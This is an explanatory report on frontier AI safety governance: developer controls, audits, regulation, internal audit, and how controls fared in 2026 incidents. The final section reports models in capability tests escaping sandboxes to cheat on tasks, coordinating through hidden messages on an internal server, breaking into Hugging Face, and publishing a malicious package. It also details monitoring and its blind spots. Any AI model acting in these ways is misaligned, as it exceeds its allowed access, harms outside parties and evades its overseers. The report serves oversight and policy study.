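# Third-party audits, operational controls and regulation as safeguards against risks from advanced AI

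## What are controls, audits and regulation meant to protect against?

To guard against serious harm from advanced AI, AI developers run controls on their own work, outside bodies audit those developers, and governments set and enforce rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for audits, intended to supplement company controls and regulation, not replace them.

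All of this concerns the small number of companies, called *frontier developers*, that train *frontier models*. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Software that drives a robotaxi is not a frontier model, however good it is, because it does only one thing.

Definitions of frontier AI vary. Brundage and colleagues include models whose performance across a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. They also count a company as a developer if it substantially extends an existing model, for instance by training it further. Several US state laws instead set a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. A count of operations is easier to administer, and a company can tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods change.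 Early rules were based on the computing power used in a model's first, general phase of training. Developers now get more of a model's ability from later training by trial and reward, and from letting the model compute for longer on each answer. Definitions based on capability can also miss dangerous models, since a specialised model could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests.

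### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at harms traceable to something an AI company did or failed to do. They sort these harms into four categories.

The most familiar risk is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal group using a model to write the code for a cyberattack. Other examples are fraud, mass disinformation and help with biological or chemical weapons.

The second category is unintended behaviour, in which a model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as permanently deleting files that a business needs. The system may still be pursuing some goal coherently. Brundage and colleagues also include loss of control here, meaning that people can no longer monitor or correct a system, or that the system resists their attempts. Other writers treat loss of control as a separate category. The incidents of 2026, in which AI models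 broke into real outside systems during tests, were unintended behaviour.

Controls, audits and regulation are also meant to protect against theft of models and tampering with them. A thief might copy a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An insider or a foreign agency might also sabotage a model or steal customers' data.

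The last category is wider social harm that arises from how people and AI systems interact. For example, a user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without any attacker being involved, and the product may be working as designed.

To check the list for gaps, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. The four categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list covers the kinds of problems that have already occurred, but it reveals little about new kinds. The list also deliberately omits some risks, such as people losing skills because they hand their thinking to machines, or economy-wide upheaval. No single company's conduct explains these, so an audit of one company is a poor tool for addressing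 them.

Laws and company policies cover some of the four risks more fully than others. Brundage and colleagues judge that all the documents they compared fully cover information security. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, while company policies and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover these only partly. The two state laws do not cover the social harms at all. Much of the debate is about a narrower idea, *catastrophic risk*, a term that laws and company policies use only for mass casualties or very large damage.

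### Who acts, with what power, and when

| Safeguard | Who acts | Power | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | The developer | Can change, delay or cancel its own work | Throughout development, testing, release and use |
| External audit | An outside body with access to non-public information | Can examine, conclude and report, but not give orders | At intervals, or after an event such as a release or an incident |
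| Regulation | A legislature or government agency | Can impose duties, demand information and punish breaches | Sets rules in advance; usually enforces them after a breach |

An *operational control* is a procedure or technical measure that a developer applies to its own work to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for attack code and a rule that two people must approve any access to a model's weights. Developers set out many of their commitments in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a specified level of capability.

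An *external audit*, or third-party audit, is an outside body's check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. An auditor can confirm that a company kept a weak promise without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They therefore want auditors to apply the law and good industry practice as well as the company's own policy.

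Regulation can set standards and penalize companies that ignore them. In practice it overlaps with audits and controls, because a law may require a company to hire an auditor or adopt certain controls. Governments can also do some of the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, with the developers' cooperation.

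### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification

People often use these four words interchangeably. Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by sending it a thousand such requests and counting the refusals. *Verification* determines whether a particular claim is true. An outsider might repeat the count, or check in the logs whether the testers used the version of the model that customers get.

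An *audit* is broader than an evaluation or a verified claim, and draws on both. A qualified party examines records, technology and working practices, often interviews staff, and compares the findings with the criteria. The confidence its conclusion deserves depends on the auditor's access and methods, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to express this. *Certification* is a formal statement that a product or company met a standard. Certificates tend to remain in force after the facts have changed. AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

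The most common mistake is to treat a good evaluation as a good audit. A high score describes one model under test conditions. A customer cannot learn from it who could copy the weights, or whether managers pay attention when a score is bad. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an *abstraction error*, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. The risk is real, because up to the end of 2025 outside assessors of frontier AI mostly ran evaluations and paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk.

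### The three lines model

A company with many controls has to decide who runs them and who checks that they work. Many large organisations use the *three lines model* from corporate risk management. The first line is the operating staff, who make and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is a risk function, which may include compliance and security specialists. It advises the operating staff, monitors them and challenges their judgement. The third is *internal audit*, which is independent of management, checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board.

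Nobody knows who invented the three lines model. *Three lines of defence* (Turner, 2022) dates the UK financial regulator's first reference to it to 2003, when the regulator remarked that a number of firms had already adopted it, though no rule required them to. Regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis because boards had failed to consider the risks in their own strategies, according to *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published a formal version in 2013 under the name "three lines of defence". The IIA (2020) later dropped "of defence" from the name, reasoning that decisions about risk concern opportunities as much as defence. It issued its current statement on the model on 8 July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims,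 2026) describes the core structure as unchanged.

According to the IIA, the roles in all three lines operate at the same time, not in numbered order. The risk function is never fully independent, whatever its reporting lines, because it is part of management. Internal audit can be, but if its head also has second-line duties, they partly check their own work. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed internal audit and risk professionals in late 2025. Of these, 72% said their organisation uses the model, though that figure is probably high given who answered. 32% said their head of internal audit also had second-line duties, most often for the company's risk management programme.

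An AI company could fill the three roles with mostly familiar kinds of staff. The researchers and product managers who build a model would test it, train it to refuse dangerous requests and protect its weights, and a senior executive would be accountable for the result. Risk, legal and compliance staff would draft policies, help with specialised work such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and question results that look too good. Internal auditors would review all of this for the board, which otherwise hears about safety mainly from the executives it oversees. This arrangement is meant to ensure that someone is responsible for each risk and that someone notices when a policy isn't working in practice.

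It is hard to say whether it would turn out that way. Davies and Zhivitskaya call the model's effectiveness untested even in finance, where it is most established, and ask whether it gives a false sense of security. When several groups are looking for problems, each may assume that another has caught them. Risk staff may also see only what the operating staff choose to show them. Good evidence is unlikely to arrive soon, since nobody can randomly assign organisational structures to companies, and no two companies apply the model in the same way.

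In one cautionary case, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo who were under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts in customers' names without their consent. The bank eventually fired over 5,300 people. Turner concludes that business managers, the risk and compliance functions and internal audit all failed to prevent or stop it. An investigation commissioned by the board blamed the sales culture, a structure that gave divisional heads too much freedom, and leaders who did not want to question a profitable sales model. Turner argues that when senior leaders are at fault, external auditors and regulators are the next layer of defence.

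Those outsiders are not part of the three lines, which are all inside the company. The IIA lists external assurance providers separately and counts regulators among a company's stakeholders. Turner discusses a proposal from the Financial Stability Institute to make bank supervisors and external auditors a fourth line. The objection is that a firm does not control these supervisors and auditors, and should not need a regulator to keep it within its own risk limits. Discussions of AI safety often use "line of defence" more loosely, for any safeguard, inside or outside the company, that should stop harm other safeguards have let through.

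### One release decision, from the inside out

A hypothetical developer has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. The developer's safety framework requires a filter against cyberattack requests once a model can break into ordinary company networks without human help.

The team that built the model tests it and finds that it can break into two of twenty practice networks, so they hold the release and build the filter. Because they control the model, they can immediately prevent the most obvious danger, which is an unprotected model in public hands. But they are also under the most pressure to release it, because they have promised a launch date.

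A risk officer notices in the test report that the testers gave up on each network after an hour, and asks for a longer run. Given a full day, the model gets into nine networks, and the filter turns out to be too weak for a model this capable. The company delays the launch by a month. The chief executive could have overruled the officer, since both belong to management.

Internal auditors review how the company makes release decisions, but have no vote on this one. They find that managers signed the approval forms for the last two models before the tests had finished, and they report this to the board. Unlike the risk officer, the board can order the chief executive to delay the release.

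The external auditor has access to internal records and no stake in the launch date. The company has announced that its filter will cover every user, but the records show that several large customers will get a version without it. The auditor cannot forbid the release but can withhold a favourable conclusion. Customers or insurers who rely on that conclusion may then refuse to do business with the company until it changes its plans or its announcement.

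The regulator's role begins before the audit and continues after the model's release. A law may have required the company to publish its safety framework, which gave the auditor a standard to check the company against. If the company releases the model in breach of the law, the agency can seek a penalty, and the prospect of one gives the chief executive a reason to listen to the risk officer. If criminals then use the model in an attack, a duty to report the incident lets the agency learn of it and perhaps warn others, though too late to help the first victims.

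Even a well-handled release decision would not prevent every harm. During the month's delay, the company's own engineers were using the unfiltered model every day, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do damage without reaching an outside customer. The model may also have a dangerous ability that nobody at the company thought to test for. In that case, the risk officer, the internal auditors and the regulator all read reports that omit it, and an external auditor who brings their own tests has the best chance of finding it.

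## Which operational controls do AI developers use, and who inside the company checks them?

Developers apply operational controls long before they release a model. Most public detail about these controls comes from three safety frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025. All three began as voluntary documents. Several laws now require developers to publish something similar. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May for that purpose, but still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

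### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do and commits the developer to a response once a model can do it. OpenAI sets two levels of threshold, *High* and *Critical*, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a High model is one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI says it will respond to a Critical model by acting to "halt further development" until it has specified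 safeguards that would be adequate.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it has set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff then report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that it works. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

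Anthropic has four thresholds. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can do the work of the few experts able to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, most likely inside an AI company. Anthropic considers the fourth, automated research, met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the change.

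Doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled in speed only when that gain comes in a single year. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is even further off. It requires either a research agent better than human scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

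In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets earlier alert thresholds to give staff time to prepare a response, and internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, approve the response. In the framework's third version, the company extended its safety reviews to cover large internal deployments as well as public launches.

For a threshold to work, the company has to test in time, reach the right answer and then keep its promise. Dated records can show whether it tested in time and kept its promise, but it is harder to show that its answer was right. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and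 such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its threshold for Critical cyber capability. *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September, the first at that level. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. The company cited both Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Since the pause began before the Astra announcement, the incident may have been its main cause. The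 threshold more clearly affected work on Astra itself. Because the model might be Critical, OpenAI required its strictest security for that work, and many jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to environments that met the new standard.

The delays to Astra are decent evidence that a threshold can significantly hold back a developer. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had pointed out that the responses to Critical models were still unspecified. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still describing the revision as future work. The rule required OpenAI to halt until it had written a standard, and OpenAI was responsible for deciding what that standard would be.

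Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not count as met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other causes were slowing it by as much. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But several of the policy's duties apply to models that have crossed the threshold, so a finding about the company's general progress does not necessarily trigger them.

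### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to vetted customers, then to everybody. Reaching a threshold usually triggers a staged release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a deployment goes ahead. Trusted users can get exemptions from the filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that it vets a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and that this vetting makes up for the looser filter.

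Developers also have rules for using models inside the company, but these are newer and less extensive. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before it deploys a model rated High for cyber capability internally on a large scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Because the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, staff may have been using the model for some time before the public hears of it.

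In a staged release, the evidence for giving the next group access is whether the safeguards have held at each stage so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one fairly demanding test. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past its filters, and it set a goal of developing an internal method that could match all of those outsiders combined. It built an automated system, compared the results with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. The comparison with outsiders gives the claim more weight than an internal pass mark would, but Anthropic still judged the result itself.

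### Restricted access to model weights

Developers limit who can access a model's weights to prevent theft. Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels and tightens security when its models approach a threshold for weapons-related capabilities. It activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025.

Under the plans for that level, which Anthropic published in October 2024, an employee requesting access ordinarily gives a reason, confirms their identity with a hardware device and gets another employee's approval. The permission is temporary and as narrow as the task allows. Researchers get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights, and security staff monitor who opens what. The plans also include decoys, such as fake weight files. No employee has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one is a clear sign of trouble.

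Access logs, approvals and the results of simulated break-ins can show that such a system works as designed. The absence of a known theft is much weaker evidence, since a competent thief would try to leave no trace. The control's scope also matters. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

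At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole than it promises to do itself, including controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. It promises to run research projects on unusually strong security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for signs of misconduct by people or models.

### Isolation of test environments

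Developers train and test models in *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation whenever a research job runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. Engineers then reviewed each job and decided which could safely resume.

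OpenAI designs its controls so that a single compromised job or supporting service should not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent privileges. To check whether the barriers hold, it is investing in automated tests in which its own models attack them continuously. These tests provide better evidence than a network diagram, which only shows what engineers intended, but they are limited because the company chooses the attacks.

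### Monitoring of models at work inside the company

Developers isolate a model to limit what it can reach, and monitor it to learn what it is trying to do. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every job that involved tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors every use that involves tools.

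The system works in stages to save money. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at each token, or word fragment, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all get a page. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, which is the right default. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, and this large expense is probably one reason coverage had been partial.

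To show that its monitoring works, a company has to measure what the monitoring misses. It can plant known examples of bad behaviour and count how many the system catches, and its staff can check a sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. Anthropic reports evaluations of its own offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact. It also rates how well its controls as a whole protect against misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its developers did not intend. It judges catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about "likely to be mitigated", but harm from pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice only "somewhat likely" to be.

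### Incident response and the authority to halt a model

An alert is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. Anthropic planned a rapid response to users' attempts to get around its filters, in which engineers patch the weakness, retrain the filter and test it. Until a patch is ready, they can change the model's standing instructions, and a human reviewer handles unclear cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, covers incident response and disclosure alongside the controls for research, internal use and public release. Evidence that incident response works comes from a timeline of who knew what, when they acted and whether the fix kept working, and from drills for emergencies that have not happened yet.

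Developers also need technical systems for stopping a model. A large developer runs many jobs at once, and an engineer who decides to stop one must be able to find it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, model output stops as well.

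The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, the alert could take half an hour and the teams then had another half-hour to act, so a halt could come an hour after the monitoring first surfaced the problem. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November outline, the company trains models without an internet connection, and the work now stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

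Duty staff at OpenAI can pause a job for an afternoon, but the leadership decides whether to cancel a model, and the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Whoever wanted to continue a run would then have to argue for it, whereas today the burden usually falls on whoever wants to stop. OpenAI describes this as a framework in progress and says that a safety case for an AI model will be hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

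### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known rule for when to pause AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under this policy Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

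Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety; it will then delay until its own protections are as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay.

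Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to make a persuasive case. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had made little headway. Third, some of the protections it had expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass, but it argued that this would have betrayed the policy's intent.

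These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while careless competitors continue, those competitors will set the pace of development and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

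Critics answered that the promise was meant for exactly this situation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

The feasibility argument is the strongest of the three. A company that promises the impossible will eventually stop for good or reinterpret the promise, and Anthropic at least announced the change before it reached the higher levels. The argument from ambiguity is weaker, because Anthropic reports that it added the safeguards even in unclear cases. The new conditions also don't commit Anthropic to any delay in the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

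OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception since April 2025. It may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. Anthropic's chief executive sets out his case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but he still calls a pause in AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable. He hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over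 time. A chief executive who can decide on a pause can also end it, even if it is sincere.

### Risk functions, boards and staff

In the three lines model, a risk function should challenge the people who build the product. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the scaling policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, approves development and deployment decisions, and receives reports of breaches. Giving one person all these powers can help get things done, but an officer who approved a release is badly placed to find fault with it later.

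OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a classic second line, since it reviews and recommends while others decide. A preparedness team has done the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. Whichever account is right, a developer can reorganise its risk function without outside approval.

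Company boards get involved at different stages. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the leadership's decisions and has had authority to delay a release since 2024. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with power to appoint directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must explicitly approve before the company goes ahead. The extra check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument the most convenient. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

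Staff often know about a problem before any committee does. Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one of the available recipients is an executive outside the officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly account of all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, which makes it harder for managers to hide one. Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation, and any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns. An update in March 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful because many people would ask a question long before they would make an accusation.

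Staff can report problems only if they have enough information to notice them. Anthropic gave its full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance until July 2026, when it narrowed distribution to a group of at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about its framework. Employees can also request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, except where the material is highly sensitive.

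| Body | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk function | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group; preparedness team (status disputed) | Internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council |
| Board-level oversight | Full board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the parent company, Alphabet |
| Staff channel | Reporting process specific to the safety policy | Raising Concerns Policy | California law requires an anonymous channel |
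| Internal audit of AI safety | No unit described; internal reviews and a yearly outside check of procedure | No unit described in the framework | Alphabet has a corporate internal audit function; no published audits of frontier AI safety |

### The case for internal audit

The last row is the emptiest. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it applies its policy, but does not say that the reviewers are independent of management. Such reviews can still find problems. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That change may well have been right, but an independent reviewer ought to question it, since the company missed a deadline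 and then gave itself a longer one. The yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were any good.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that frontier AI developers should set up an internal audit unit, as large firms in other industries already have. His reasons are that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers don't seem to follow established good practice in managing risk. An internal audit unit could identify practices that aren't working, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than executives provide, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett does not think this would be enough, but he considers it an obvious first step.

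Under internal auditing standards, the head of internal audit assesses the company's risks at least once a year and draws up an audit plan for the board. At an AI developer, the first audit of the year might compare the dates of safety tests with the dates on which managers approved releases. The next might check the list of people with access to model weights for employees who have changed jobs or left. The auditors could also ask for an unannounced drill of the shutdown system and time it, including how long people take to agree on who makes the decision. Later in the year they would follow up on earlier findings, because managers often agree to a recommendation and then don't act on it. They would report to the board throughout the year, sometimes without executives present.

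Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, because engineers have to explain and document their work. In a company that ships a new model every few months, they will resent this. He also accepts that senior management can capture the audit unit. A chief executive who influences the auditors' budget and careers can sway their findings without giving any instructions, so it matters a great deal that the auditors report to the board.

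His third concession is that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor from a bank can check whether a form has a signature, but may not notice that the test behind the form was too easy. The people who would notice mostly work on the company's own safety and evaluation teams. Professional standards bar auditors from reviewing work they were responsible for in the previous year, so the best-informed recruits would at first have to stay away from the audits where they would be most useful.

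## How did operational controls perform in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their capabilities. OpenAI traced an attack on Hugging Face to two of its models. Anthropic found four incidents involving its own models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found another while testing models from both companies. In all of these tests, staff had switched off the filters that stop released models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that they could measure the most a model could do. They relied on the test environment to contain the models and on monitoring to detect any escape.

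| Incident | Control that should have prevented it | Why it did not | Who noticed, and how long it took | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July | A sealed test environment | Models got online through flaws in an internal server; staff had let a test continue after an earlier alert | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its models on 20 July, nine days after the breach began | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, clearer authority to stop a test |
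| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | A test environment with no internet access | Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other and left the connection open | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure; up to about three months | Live blocking of escape attempts, new rules for testing partners |
| Anthropic, fourth incident, January | The same | The same | Anthropic, in August, after its first search missed the case; about seven months | A much wider search of past transcripts |
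| AISI, July | Limits on internet access and live monitoring | AISI allowed open access on purpose and had no monitoring designed for the test | AISI's general security monitoring; about three days | Internet access only where staff can justify it, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but models could fetch software they needed during a test from an internal server, and many jobs shared one login to that server. The models found previously unknown flaws in the server and used them to get online in an attempt to cheat on their test. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of this.

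There had been signs of trouble since May, when models in training began using the server to leave each other messages asking for files they couldn't reach. By 26 May some had used it to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to a cybersecurity test in which models were using the server to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy activity by the models had crashed the server, responders found that models had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it with some of the flaws fixed. They let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, and by the next day models were back on the internet.

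The monitoring had therefore worked at least twice before the attack, and the bigger failure was how people responded to the alerts. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the messages between models mattered, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack with its own tests. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert that set off OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July and concerned the models' activity inside its own network, not the break-in. On 20 July the two companies compared notes and found that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations. By then Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder.

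OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because its earlier monitoring covered research only partially. But OpenAI built the new system knowing what to look for, and an earlier page would have helped only if its recipients had responded differently from the staff on duty on 27 June. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing work may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring.

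Removing tasks that no model has ever solved would have been a simpler control, and it might have helped too. The test OpenAI was running had 198 of them among its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed on their message board. Removing them would not have fixed the server, but it would have given the models much less reason to probe it.

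### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models already had internet access in the tests, so they did not need to escape. Anthropic had hired a partner, Irregular, to build some of its test environments, and the instructions in these tests said that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open.

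Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Within a day, it found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. The repository's security system removed the package after about an hour. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular was watching the test closely enough to intervene.

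The fourth incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is fairly good evidence that the company did not miss a similar incident, although it depends on Claude's ability to recognise one.

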